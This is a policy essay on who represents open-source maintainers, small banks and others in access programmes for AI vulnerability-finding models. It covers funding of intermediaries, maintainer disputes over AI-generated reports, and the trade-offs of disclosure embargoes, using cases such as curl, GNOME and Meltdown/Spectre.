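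Under a system California's voters approved in 1988, consumer groups can challenge a proposed insurance price rise, and the company pays their reasonable legal and expert fees if they contribute something substantial. The company can't punish a group for opposing it by cutting a grant. But the insurance commissioner can change the payment rules, and the current one, Ricardo Lara, has done so, presenting the changes as a way to broaden participation. Consumer Watchdog (2025), which takes part in these cases and so has an interest in the fees, said the changes would do nothing to encourage new groups. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026, and Americans for Financial Reform's *The Next California Insurance Commissioner Must Fully Restore The Consumer Intervenor Program* (2026) carried a joint call for Lara's successor to reverse the changes.

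Public funding thus depends on politics. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that whether a state created a utility advocate depended more on political conditions than on economic ones such as rising fuel costs. According to Stein's *Perilous Proxies*, federal agencies tried similar advocates in the 1970s, but these advocates didn't last long. The state offices have lasted longer, and Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its utility advocate.

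### Letting representatives compete

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious role for such groups in *Tripartism* (1991). They began with a dilemma about inspectors. When a firm usually obeys the law, everyone may gain if the inspector overlooks trivial breaches in return for its cooperation. But a friendly inspector may start to overlook serious breaches too. Rotating inspectors would make this less likely but would also destroy the useful cooperation.

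Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and could take the firm to court if the regulator did nothing. The inspector could still be lenient when that made sense, but couldn't easily hide a bad deal.

The firm might then try to capture the group. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete to replace it. They suggested that political parties could say before an election which groups they would recognise. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group. The government would then pay the groups for the vouchers they received and consult those that collected the most.

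A group can have influence without attending every meeting. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a place "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body had reason to keep it informed, because the federation would probably find out about a bad standard later and make trouble.

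Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it worked. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argued that they underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. For example, a consumer group with the power to sue could use it to please its own donors, and a rival might win the role through skill at fundraising rather than at representation.

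In an AI access programme, this proposal would mean showing a maintainers' group the reasons for refusals, with applicants' secrets removed, and letting other groups seek to replace it. Maintainers would have to choose which group represents them, because if the developer chose, each group would have a reason to be more agreeable to the developer than its rivals.

### Anthropic's gifts to open-source bodies

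When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it also announced $4 million in donations. It gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million for open-source security, in credits for using its Claude models, and said it would begin with a few large pilot grants.

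The $2.5 million gift is small for the Linux Foundation as a whole, which takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Five top-tier members would have paid that much in one year at the 2018 rate. The gift matters more to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which are much smaller. Apache has usually raised only a few million dollars a year, so $1.5 million could be a large part of one year's income. That $1.5 million is also more than Texas gives its insurance advocate each year.

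Anthropic has already paid the April donations in cash, so any pressure would come from the hope of another gift. A foundation that spends the money on a single project can manage without a second gift, but one that hires permanent staff will need to replace the money when it runs out, and Anthropic is an obvious place to ask.

Credits create a different kind of dependence. Their face value is almost nine times the donations, but a foundation can't use them to pay a maintainer's wages, and they probably cost Anthropic less than $35 million to provide. A foundation that builds its scanning system around Claude will need more credits or cash to keep it running. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview once their first credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) read and $125 per million written. Switching to another company's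 model would take time and might require testing everything again.

Nobody has shown that this money changed a foundation's position on access. The Linux Foundation praised Project Glasswing at its launch, but it might well have done so without a donation, because it wanted the model for maintainers. The evidence is much weaker than for the App Association, whose former employees described the sponsor's influence on policy.

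A better test would be a dispute in which most maintainers wanted Anthropic to limit the number of reports its partners send, and Anthropic refused. If Apache and the Linux Foundation stayed silent while comparable foundations without Anthropic's money protested, that would be good reason to suspect that the gifts had influenced them. Even then, they might have stayed silent because they think more reports make software safer.

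Both foundations could make such a judgment easier by publishing how much each AI developer gives them in cash and credits, what share of the relevant project's budget that is, and whether the gift has conditions. They could also ask for grants that last several years, so that they needn't worry about renewal every time they disagree with a donor. A common fund that several developers pay into, with maintainers deciding who receives the money, would be even safer, though it would give little protection against a demand that all the developers shared.

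### Access for small banks and hospitals

JPMorganChase received Mythos Preview at launch, but small banks and hospitals also have software to protect, and many have few security staff. A trade association could request access for them, as could one of the organisations through which banks or hospitals warn each other about attacks. But neither the April nor the August announcement includes a way for such organisations to apply on their members' behalf.

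Anthropic plans to reach teams defending hospitals, utilities and financial systems mainly through their suppliers. In August it said the fastest way to help these teams was to build its strongest models into the products they already use. It invited companies that sell security products to register their interest.

This is quick and lowers the risk of misuse, but it leaves small banks relying on a vendor to press their case. A vendor with a thousand small banks as customers has a strong reason to ask Anthropic for access, because it can sell them the results. It has much less reason to ask for lower prices for the banks, or for a way for them to use the model without buying its product.

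Since October a bank's own security specialist has been able to apply for Defense Access, but a bank that leaves security to a supplier might not have one. If Anthropic allowed it, the bank's trade association could hire a few specialists to check software that many members use. Members would pay the specialists' salaries through their fees, so the specialists could tell Anthropic or a vendor that a product was too expensive without risking their pay.

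## Disagreement among the people represented

A representative with secure funding still has to decide what to say when the people it speaks for disagree. Open-source maintainers, for example, disagree about how many AI-generated reports of flaws they should receive, how quickly, and whether the reports should stay secret, and some don't want them at all.

### What different projects ask for

The Apache Software Foundation has been among the groups most welcoming of AI security scans. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, its security team found Mythos scans of two Apache projects specific and well reasoned, and then only had to work out how to use such scans well. Anthropic's donation paid for the work that followed, so Apache had some reason to speak favourably. But Anton Arapov of OpenSSL was just as positive, saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from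 people and sometimes better, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*.

Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It may have missed some patches, but even twice as many would leave about three-quarters of the flaws open.

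Nick Wellnhofer objected instead to security embargoes. In 2025 he was the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a library for reading XML files that Apple, Google and Microsoft all use in their products. Security reports were taking him several hours a week, so that May he announced that he would no longer honour embargoes, but would publish each report when it arrived and fix the flaw when he had time. According to *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025), the project had received about $11,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Google. Wellnhofer thought most of the secrecy around flaws was "just theater", and that it would be better if large companies stopped using libxml2.

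Wellnhofer's complaint was about secrecy and unpaid work. A survey limited to whether maintainers wanted AI-generated reports would have missed it, because a maintainer could welcome the reports and still refuse to keep them secret.

### GNOME and the projects that ban AI content

GNOME, a Linux desktop, consists of many projects with their own maintainers. Several have adopted a policy first written for Loupe, GNOME's image viewer. It bans AI-generated content in code, documentation and bug reports, with an exception for translation into English. The stated reasons are concerns about quality and copyright.

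Michael Catanzaro, who coordinated security reports for GNOME, announced in July 2026 that from August he would publish a flaw 30 days after receiving the report, instead of 90. His reason was that maintainers almost always fixed a flaw within three weeks or never fixed it (GNOME, 2026). The extra 60 days under the old deadline mostly delayed repairs, because outside contributors sometimes stepped in once a flaw was public. The shorter deadline probably suits GNOME as a whole, though it is hard on the occasional maintainer who needs six weeks.

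Catanzaro also stopped forwarding security reports to projects that ban AI content, because nearly all the reports contained some. He would tell the maintainers that a report existed and close it in GNOME's private tracker. The maintainers couldn't open that tracker, so they might know their project had a flaw but be unable to read the details. Catanzaro noticed this and suggested giving all GNOME developers access.

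On the oss-security mailing list, Wheeler defended him for doing what those projects had asked. Pipping replied that respecting their request would mean forwarding any report that might not involve AI. Pipping has a point, because the new rule also held back reports that people had written without help. Catanzaro preferred to treat all reports alike, since people rarely disclose that they used AI and he didn't want to guess.

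He later took a harder line in GNOME's *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026). He proposed that projects that kept the ban should leave GNOME's code-hosting service, and that other GNOME software should stop depending on them. He argued that AI had become so good at finding flaws that a ban on AI-generated reports was now almost a ban on all security reports. Reports made in the first nine months of 2026 had led to 141 entries for GNOME in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, compared with 13 for all of 2023.

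Supporters of the ban could cite GNOME's experience of paying for reports, but it is better evidence against bounties than against AI. Between June 2024 and February 2026, a bounty scheme for three GNOME libraries received 298 reports and accepted only 71. Catanzaro, who reviewed them, agreed that many were very bad, but found that people who expected no payment sent much better ones.

Catanzaro stopped tracking new reports on 1 October, when he was about to leave his job at Red Hat, and nobody volunteered to replace him. Projects on both sides of the argument now have no coordinator.

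### How curl changed its mind

The wishes of one project's maintainers can also change quickly. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg complained in his blog post *Death by a thousand slops* that worthless AI-generated reports took up the time of curl's maintainers, some of whom might have only three hours a week for the project, and strained them emotionally. By May 2026 the reports were much better, but more than one was arriving every day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in *26th May 2026*.

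In July curl accepted reports of flaws only through its paid support contracts. The maintainers caught up on other work and took holidays, and Stenberg called the break possibly their best decision in a long while. No company bought a support contract to keep access to them during the break. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though some may have expected free help to resume in August.

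The reports did resume. In October Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a single release would fix 22 flaws, including the first since 2023 that curl rated as high severity. Later that month curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90 percent of the reports it received fell below high severity. Stenberg explained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that early publication lets anyone help assess and repair the flaws, though he accepted that it also gives attackers slightly longer to use them.

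The curl project stopped paying for reports in January. A foundation that asked Stenberg then what the project wanted would have needed to ask again by the autumn.

### A vote among 1,000 projects

Suppose a foundation asks 1,000 projects how they want to receive AI-generated reports. Of these, 550 want every report at once, 300 want a few at a time, and 150 want none. The foundation tells an AI developer that maintainers have voted for immediate reports.

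The developer's partners have found 20 flaws in each project and publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it. Of the 1,000 projects, 550 can repair all 20 flaws within 90 days, 300 can repair two a month, and 150 repair nothing that an AI has reported. The table shows what happens to the 20,000 flaws after 90 days under each of three rules.

| Rule | Repaired | Public but not repaired | Secret and not repaired |
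| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every project gets all 20 reports at once | 12,800 | 7,200 | 0 |
| Every project gets two reports a month | 5,100 | 300 | 14,600 |
| Each project gets what it asked for | 12,800 | 0 | 7,200 |

The majority's rule gives the 550 everything they wanted. But each of the 300 projects that wanted fewer reports now has 14 flaws that any attacker can read about, and each of the 150 that wanted none has 20. A compromise of two reports a month also fails, because it makes the 550 wait for reports they could have acted on immediately, and the number of repairs falls by more than half.

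If each project gets what it asked for, the maintainers repair as many flaws as under the majority's rule, and none of the unrepaired ones become public. This is not clearly better for users, because the 7,200 secret flaws remain in the software and an attacker with a similar model might find them. Publishing them would at least let users take precautions or switch to another product.

The vote also doesn't give the foundation the mandate it claimed. Maintainers voted on what they wanted for their own projects, and someone who wants every report at once may see no reason to impose the same on a volunteer with two free hours a week. Before claiming support for a general rule, the foundation would have to ask maintainers about one.

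### When one project's refusal affects others

Suppose one of the 150 projects makes a small library that 400 of the other projects use. If that project refuses reports, the library's 20 flaws stay in all 400, including many whose maintainers wanted every report at once. The people who use those programs have probably never heard of the library.

In the oss-security discussion of GNOME's rules, Aaron (2026) asked for a list of the projects that ban AI-generated reports. He suggested that Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, might declare these projects ineligible for security support. He also thought users should avoid opening files from untrusted sources with these projects' software. The list would let users protect themselves without forcing any maintainer to read a report, though attackers could also use it to choose targets.

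Stenberg rejects the common advice to ignore AI-generated reports. He thinks a project betrays its users if it ignores real flaws because an AI found them. But he is paid to work on curl full time and sells support for it. Wellnhofer was a volunteer, and large companies had adopted his software without paying much towards it, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same effort from him.

Catanzaro separates permission to report a flaw from a duty to repair it, which seems the best way to handle this disagreement. He asked maintainers to stop prohibiting reports, but told volunteers that they needn't fix security flaws or put them ahead of other work. Maintainers have a strong right to refuse unpaid work, but it is much less clear that one maintainer may decide whether a Linux distribution learns of a flaw it could repair itself. If a maintainer refuses a report, an intermediary could respect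 that and send it to the distributions instead.

### Whom advocacy groups leave out

In *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch studied how organisations treat minorities among their own members. She surveyed 286 American groups that worked on behalf of women, racial minorities and people on low incomes, and interviewed 40 of their officers. She asked how active each group was on several kinds of issue. For example, violence against women could affect any member of a women's organisation, and equal pay affected most of them. Affirmative action in higher education mainly affected women who were already relatively well off, while welfare reform mainly affected poor women.

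The groups did most on issues that affected a majority of their members. But they worked harder for a well-off minority of members than for a disadvantaged one, so the size of a subgroup can't be the whole explanation. Officers tended to describe the concerns of better-off members as though everyone shared them, and those of disadvantaged members as too narrow.

Strolovitch's evidence comes from what groups told her about their own work, and officers had reason to exaggerate how much they did for their poorest members. If they exaggerated, the true gap is larger than the one she found. She thought organisations could narrow it by giving extra weight to disadvantaged members when setting priorities, which she called *affirmative advocacy*.

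A maintainers' association might easily make the same mistake. Early access to a new model mainly helps projects with enough people to use it, while a limit on reports helps a volunteer working alone. The association could treat early access as a concern of all maintainers and the limit as a special request, especially if its officers came from the larger projects.

Many bodies don't include the affected people at all. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a report by the non-profit MSI Integrity, reviewed 40 multistakeholder bodies that set human rights standards for companies. Companies and advocacy organisations usually had seats on the governing bodies, but the people the standards should protect, such as factory workers and residents near mines, seldom did. An advocacy organisation may know a great deal about factory workers, but Strolovitch's findings are a reason to check which workers it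 listens to. MSI Integrity concluded that these bodies had been useful places for companies and campaigners to talk, but had not protected people's rights effectively.

### Separate chambers and guaranteed shares

One remedy is to give each side a fixed share of the votes, however many members it has. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies can't win a vote by recruiting more timber companies.

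If the 1,000 projects voted in three chambers, each with a veto, the 150 that want no reports would have as many votes as the 550 that want them all. The 150 could block a rule that sent every report to everyone, but the 550 could block any limit. The chambers might therefore never agree on a rule, and AI developers would carry on as before. Vetoes work best when failing to decide would hurt every chamber.

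Someone also has to decide which divisions deserve a separate voting chamber. Courts face the same problem when they split a class of claimants into subclasses. Indigenous peoples have a large stake in forests but no chamber of their own at the Forest Stewardship Council, which set up a committee of Indigenous representatives to advise its board instead. Members with a guaranteed share of the votes may still not get the results they want. Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018 because it thought the council's certificates didn't protect forests reliably enough.

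Fairtrade International, which sets standards for products such as coffee and bananas, gives half the votes in its general assembly to producer networks in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the other half to the organisations that promote the Fairtrade label to shoppers. Fairtrade farmers thus have much more formal power than maintainers do in any AI access programme.

"Producers" include people with different interests. A farmer who hires pickers at harvest wants high prices and low wages, while the pickers want high wages. *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda* (Cramer et al., 2014) found that, in the areas studied, hired workers generally earned less where there were Fairtrade producers than in comparable places without them. Fairtrade replied that the study unfairly compared small farms with large commercial ones. Even if that explains the difference in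 pay, votes for farmers' organisations don't give the pickers a say. Similarly, a chamber for maintainers could leave out the contributors who sort through reports for them.

### A choice of intermediaries

People who disagree could each support a different intermediary, as Ayres and Braithwaite hoped consumers would. By the end of July 2026, open-source software had several coalitions besides Akrites.

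Athena, led by Chainguard, had about two dozen member companies in June. By then it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It removes duplicates and sends maintainers reports in batches, which might suit those who dislike a constant stream. Lightwell serves Red Hat's business customers, and the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) comes from the financial sector. In July the US government started its own scheme, Gold Eagle, which will include a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, as Poireault reported.

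Companies can choose between coalitions. A bank, for example, can join the one that best protects the software it uses, and leave if it is disappointed. Maintainers have less choice, because they can't decide which coalition a bank joins. A maintainer who likes Athena's batches can't make another coalition's members send their findings through Athena.

The coalitions may also be too similar to represent different views. Companies lead all of them except Gold Eagle, and the coalitions compete mainly to repair software quickly. None set out to speak for maintainers who want fewer reports, or for those who want none. If the coalitions don't share their findings, competition can add to the duplicate reports maintainers already receive.

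A rival started by maintainers would widen the choice more than another group of companies would. It could be small. An association of 200 volunteers who want slower reporting could tell developers so, and a larger foundation could then no longer claim that everyone agreed with it.

### Letting each project decide

No representative is necessary if each project can choose for itself. Anthropic moved towards this on 8 October 2026 with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source code and sends the results directly to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join get their reports sooner because nobody at Anthropic checks the reports first.

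Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, how to rate severity and what sort of patches they find useful. They can also pause the reports or leave. The 90-day deadline for publishing details doesn't apply to flaws that nobody at Anthropic has confirmed, so projects can take their time with them.

However, a project that leaves OSS Scanner, or never joins, still receives reports of flaws that Anthropic's staff have confirmed, under the company's usual disclosure process. Maintainers can therefore use OSS Scanner to get more reports, but not to stop them altogether. In the example, it would suit the 550 projects well and do little for the 150. Not all of the 550 could join, though. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as intended for established, widely used projects that already keep up with serious reports, and new projects don't usually qualify.

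Early results also show why projects might choose differently. Professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version and judged 85 good enough to report, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one wrong. The curl project joined in late October and soon received 45 supposed security flaws, all of low or medium severity. Its maintainers accepted five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

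The two results are compatible. The testers looked only at severe findings across 48 projects, while curl is a single project that had already repaired dozens of flaws that year and had recently raised its standard for what counts as a flaw. Stenberg still wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial, a threat he couldn't have made under a rule imposed on every project.

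Better reports might also reduce the disagreement. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Seven researchers confirmed each flaw and worked out a repair before the maintainers heard about it. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

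Some of the 300 projects that wanted reports slowly might accept them faster if the reports were this good. But the researchers spent about two days checking each project by hand. At that rate, a similar team working 220 days a year would need about 36 years to check the roughly 4,000 important repositories where someone still responds to messages. Five of the six projects might be happy with their reports while the sixth objected to AI on principle, and more checking wouldn't resolve that objection.

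Some decisions about access can't be left to individual choice. Each project can decide how to receive reports, and a maintainer can apply alone for a model, but 1,000 projects can't each choose a different date for the model's release to 200 companies. Once those companies have the model, they can scan everyone's code. If 550 projects want the reports at once, 300 want them slowly and 150 want none, an intermediary should give the developer those numbers and each group's reasons. The developer might still release the model on the date the majority prefers, but it would know that 300 projects need a limit on how many reports its partners send.

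## Consultation when the information must stay secret

During an embargo, an intermediary can't report how many maintainers support a proposal because it isn't free to ask them. Suppose a developer tells a foundation about a flaw in a library that thousands of projects use, and asks whether to publish the details after 30 days or 90. If the foundation emails 4,000 maintainers to ask which they prefer, the flaw won't stay secret for long. Otherwise, the foundation has to guess, and the maintainers can't object because they haven't heard about the decision.

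Early knowledge is also a competitive advantage. A hosting company that learns of a flaw two months early can repair its machines before the flaw becomes public, while competitors who weren't told can only start that day. If such companies fund the foundation, they may want to limit who is told even after secrecy has stopped protecting anyone.

### The case for a small circle

The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that any one party leaks the secret during the embargo and n is the number of parties that know it. If p is 1 percent, telling 20 parties gives about an 18 percent chance of a leak, and telling 200 gives about 87 percent. Consulting every small firm could therefore harm the small firms too.

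The formula assumes that every party is equally careful and that their leaks are independent. But one project that makes all its code changes in public may be riskier than dozens of discreet companies. And if the only danger were a break-in at an email service that all 200 parties used, the risk would stay at 1 percent however many joined.

The true value of p may be well below 1 percent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of security flaws since the late 1980s. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that he knew of only a few leaks by organisations the centre had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He may not have heard of every leak, and most of those flaws were probably less interesting to outsiders than a flaw in every computer.

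The formula also leaves out people who find the flaw themselves, as researchers did long before AI. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Rants of a deranged squirrel, 2026) reports that at least six researchers independently found the same Windows flaw in 2009. If q is the chance that an outsider finds and reveals the flaw during the embargo, the chance that the flaw gets out becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. The table keeps p at 1 percent.

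| Parties told | Outsiders can't find the flaw | Outsiders have a 50 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 18% | 59% |
| 200 | 87% | 93% |

Telling 20 parties instead of 200 lowers the risk by nearly 70 percentage points in the first case, but by only 34 in the second. The 180 parties left out also get no warning of a flaw that may well come out anyway. The case for telling only a small group therefore weakens as outsiders' AI tools improve.

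### Who knew about Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in most modern computer chips that could let one program read another's data. They were especially serious for cloud companies, whose customers share machines. Researchers at Google and elsewhere reported them to the chipmakers in June 2017, and the companies involved eventually agreed to keep them secret until 9 January 2018. The dates below come from TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, Intel's letter to Congress (2018), and Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018).

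| When | Who found out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team, which the chipmakers had wrongly assumed already knew |
| Around late October | Some Linux kernel maintainers |
| End of November | Red Hat |
| Late December | Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system |
| 3 January 2018, with the public | Small cloud companies, CERT/CC and the US government's own response team |

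The secret came out six days early, after outsiders noticed that Linux developers were accepting changes that slowed the system down, without the usual resistance from Linus Torvalds.

Alibaba and Lenovo, both Chinese companies, heard about the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities from Intel before the US government did, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Intel said it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. A senator said only IBM had reported contacting the US government in advance, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*.

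Some of those who knew couldn't talk to one another. According to eWeek, the senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that Intel dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three companies that sell Linux, and never told Oracle. Kroah-Hartman (2018) pointed out in his slides for a later talk, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, that most of the world runs kernel versions that don't come from such companies. So even if each company had looked after its customers perfectly, most Linux users would have had nobody acting for them.

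### What the secrecy cost, and how companies defended it

The largest cloud companies had at least 60 days to prepare, according to Digital Journal. CloudAMQP's customer notice, *Information regarding Spectre and Meltdown*, reports that Amazon and Google repaired their machines without interrupting customers, while DigitalOcean and Rackspace were still working on theirs days after the news broke. Linode (2018) postponed all unrelated maintenance. Divio, a small hosting company, protected its customers' websites by temporarily stopping anyone from changing them.

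Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and the three set up a chat channel to share news of fixes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Linode had joined by 4 January and Amazon joined later. But the companies could organise only once they knew about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, and by then the chipmakers had made all the important decisions.

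Google's *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”* said that public clouds were in many respects safer than traditional data centres, partly because few companies have several hundred security researchers. That may well be true, but even a small competitor with excellent staff couldn't have started work on the flaws in 2017 because they were still being kept secret from it.

Intel said that it had told only companies that could help protect users. It said that telling more of the industry would probably not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on Linux security, agreed that the companies had handled notification badly but thought the embargo was fairly successful. He said that if the secret had come out in July, users would have waited months for any fix.

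Cook's point is a strong argument for an embargo, but it doesn't justify leaving out people who write operating systems. He also said that work on the Linux fixes seemed to speed up once the kernel maintainers knew about the flaws. When the flaws became public, some of the Spectre fixes for Linux didn't work, and Manion listed updates for other systems that stopped computers from starting.

Most small cloud companies couldn't write repairs, but two weeks' notice would have let them keep staff available and warn customers. If 20 parties know the secret for 26 weeks and another 180 join for the last two, the chance of a leak is about 29 percent, compared with 87 percent if all 200 know from the start. These figures assume that each party has a 1 percent chance of leaking over the full 26 weeks, spread evenly. Manion similarly argued that embargoes involving more parties need to be shorter.

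Nobody inside the circle had the job of asking for this. Christopher Robinson, now Akrites' chief technology officer, worked at Red Hat at the time and said he had to be "very vocal" to get other Linux companies included. His efforts probably helped those companies, but they hadn't chosen him and presumably didn't know he was arguing for them.

### The linux-distros mailing list

Linux distributions already had a more orderly way to share secrets, a private mailing list called linux-distros where people who find flaws can warn them. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out nine criteria for joining. For example, an applicant must have users outside its own organisation, at least a year's public record of fixing flaws promptly, and someone trusted to vouch for it. Applicants make their case publicly on the oss-security list.

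Members of the linux-distros mailing list may use what they learn only to repair their own distribution, and they may not warn customers. A member that leaks must tell the list immediately and investigate the leak. The embargo gives members a head start over non-members, but it has a publicly known limit of 14 days, and less than seven is preferred. When it ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to repair it too.

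In April 2014 the operator of the linux-distros list admitted Amazon's version of Linux and turned down Qlustar, a much smaller distribution. In *Request for linux-distros list membership*, Qlustar's representative, Roland (2014), thanked the operator for his "fair reasoning" and said Qlustar might apply again. Roland may only have been polite because he hoped to reapply, but he had been given reasoning he could judge, and the firms missing from Project Glasswing's first list had not.

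Written criteria can still shut people out. In a later dispute over an application, Neal Gompa argued that an open community project can't keep an embargo without some private controls (quoted and answered in Linderud, 2023, *linux-distros list membership application*). Volunteers who do all their work in public might therefore have to change how they work before they could join.

The list also depends on people choosing to use it. In April 2026 the security company Theori published a working attack on a Linux flaw called Copy Fail before the distributions had updates ready. It had told the kernel's developers but not the distributions, according to the discussion *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*. Theori's chief executive reportedly defended this by saying the old way of coordinating no longer works at the scale AI has created.

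### The 2026 argument over embargoes

In the same discussion, Kroah-Hartman went further and rejected advance warnings altogether. He said that lists like linux-distros "are leaks", because governments wouldn't otherwise allow them to exist, and that if Linux notified anyone it would have to notify everyone. He gave no evidence of government spying on the list. Another participant replied that the difficulty of deciding who belongs on a list is no reason to leave out the distributions that obviously do. This seems right, because warning Debian gets its users a repair sooner and leaves users of a smaller distribution no worse off unless the warning leaks.

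Soon afterwards, an embargo on another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, failed without any apparent leak. A researcher with no inside knowledge noticed the fix in Linux's public code, worked out what it was for, and published an attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues like this into working attacks, so projects need to release fixes faster.

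Some maintainers had already begun to doubt that a flaw found by AI can be secret. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that handling so many reports in private was overwhelming the projects he coordinates, and that he was tempted to assume anyone could find what an AI had found. Tarreau (2026), in the same thread, said he increasingly assumed this and released fixes without drawing attention to the flaws. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected that distributions then miss important fixes. Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that distributions would eventually be able to follow the reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires.

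People who report flaws can also lose confidence in projects that drop embargoes. ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a dozen flaws to Stanley's project, OpenStack, said Stanley hadn't called any of them duplicates. It was disappointed that OpenStack had made a serious one public, and said it wouldn't have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. The company has a commercial interest in its reports looking valuable, but a maintainer who publishes every flaw immediately might hear about fewer of them.

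In June, the founding participants of Akrites took the opposite view to Tarreau's. Their open letter calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and describes an undisclosed flaw in widely used software as, in effect, a weapon. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's executive editor, doubted that this made sense, writing that if AI models are finding the flaws, the flaws aren't secret, and pretending otherwise might only delay repairs. One person replied that once the easy flaws are gone, finding serious ones will take an expert who can guide the model. Another suggested publishing every flaw immediately with a proposed repair.

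Robinson's estimate that 30 percent of Akrites' reports were duplicates suggests that both sides are partly right. Many flaws have more than one finder, but a large share of the others may have only one so far. Nobody can be sure, because attackers don't send Akrites their findings. A sensible compromise would be to keep embargoes short by default and allow longer ones for flaws that were hard to find and will take time to repair.

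### Holding people to account for secret decisions

Maintainers can vote in advance on the rules for handling flaws they can't be told about. They might decide that no embargo may last more than 30 days without a written reason, and that distributions must always get a week's warning. Their representative would then apply these rules to each flaw.

The linux-distros list shows that such rules can work for people who agree to them. Governments can also publish criteria for secret decisions. New America's *OTI Welcomes House Passage of the "Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure Reporting Act"* (2018) notes that in November 2017 the US government released a charter explaining how it decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. By contrast, the administration has not published its 2026 framework for testing AI models.

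Rules won't cover everything, so someone also has to argue for outsiders while the information is secret. This could be a delegate who agrees to keep the secret and whose employer gains nothing from early notice. CERT/CC could have played a similar role in 2017, though cloud companies hadn't elected it. It normally notifies more organisations than the chipmakers did, but no company asked for its help. The delegate would have to act as a trustee, since consulting anyone would break the embargo. They should be free to publish any objections once the embargo ends.

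Time limits on embargoes are easy to check, and many projects already have them. But a 14-day limit would have been far too short for Meltdown and Spectre, which took major companies months to repair. A long embargo could instead require renewal every month, with the delegate present, so that someone would have to explain each time why the people left out still couldn't know.

A log of who knew what, and when, would let outsiders check these decisions later. The linux-distros list has intended to publish its private messages after a delay, but hasn't done so for technical reasons. After the 2018 disclosure, Corbet asked the industry to explain what had happened in the months before kernel developers became involved. Some people said they still weren't allowed even to name the flaws. Companies could publish a cryptographic hash of each log entry when they write it, as Anthropic did with unrepaired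 flaws, so that anyone could later confirm that the entries hadn't been rewritten before their release.

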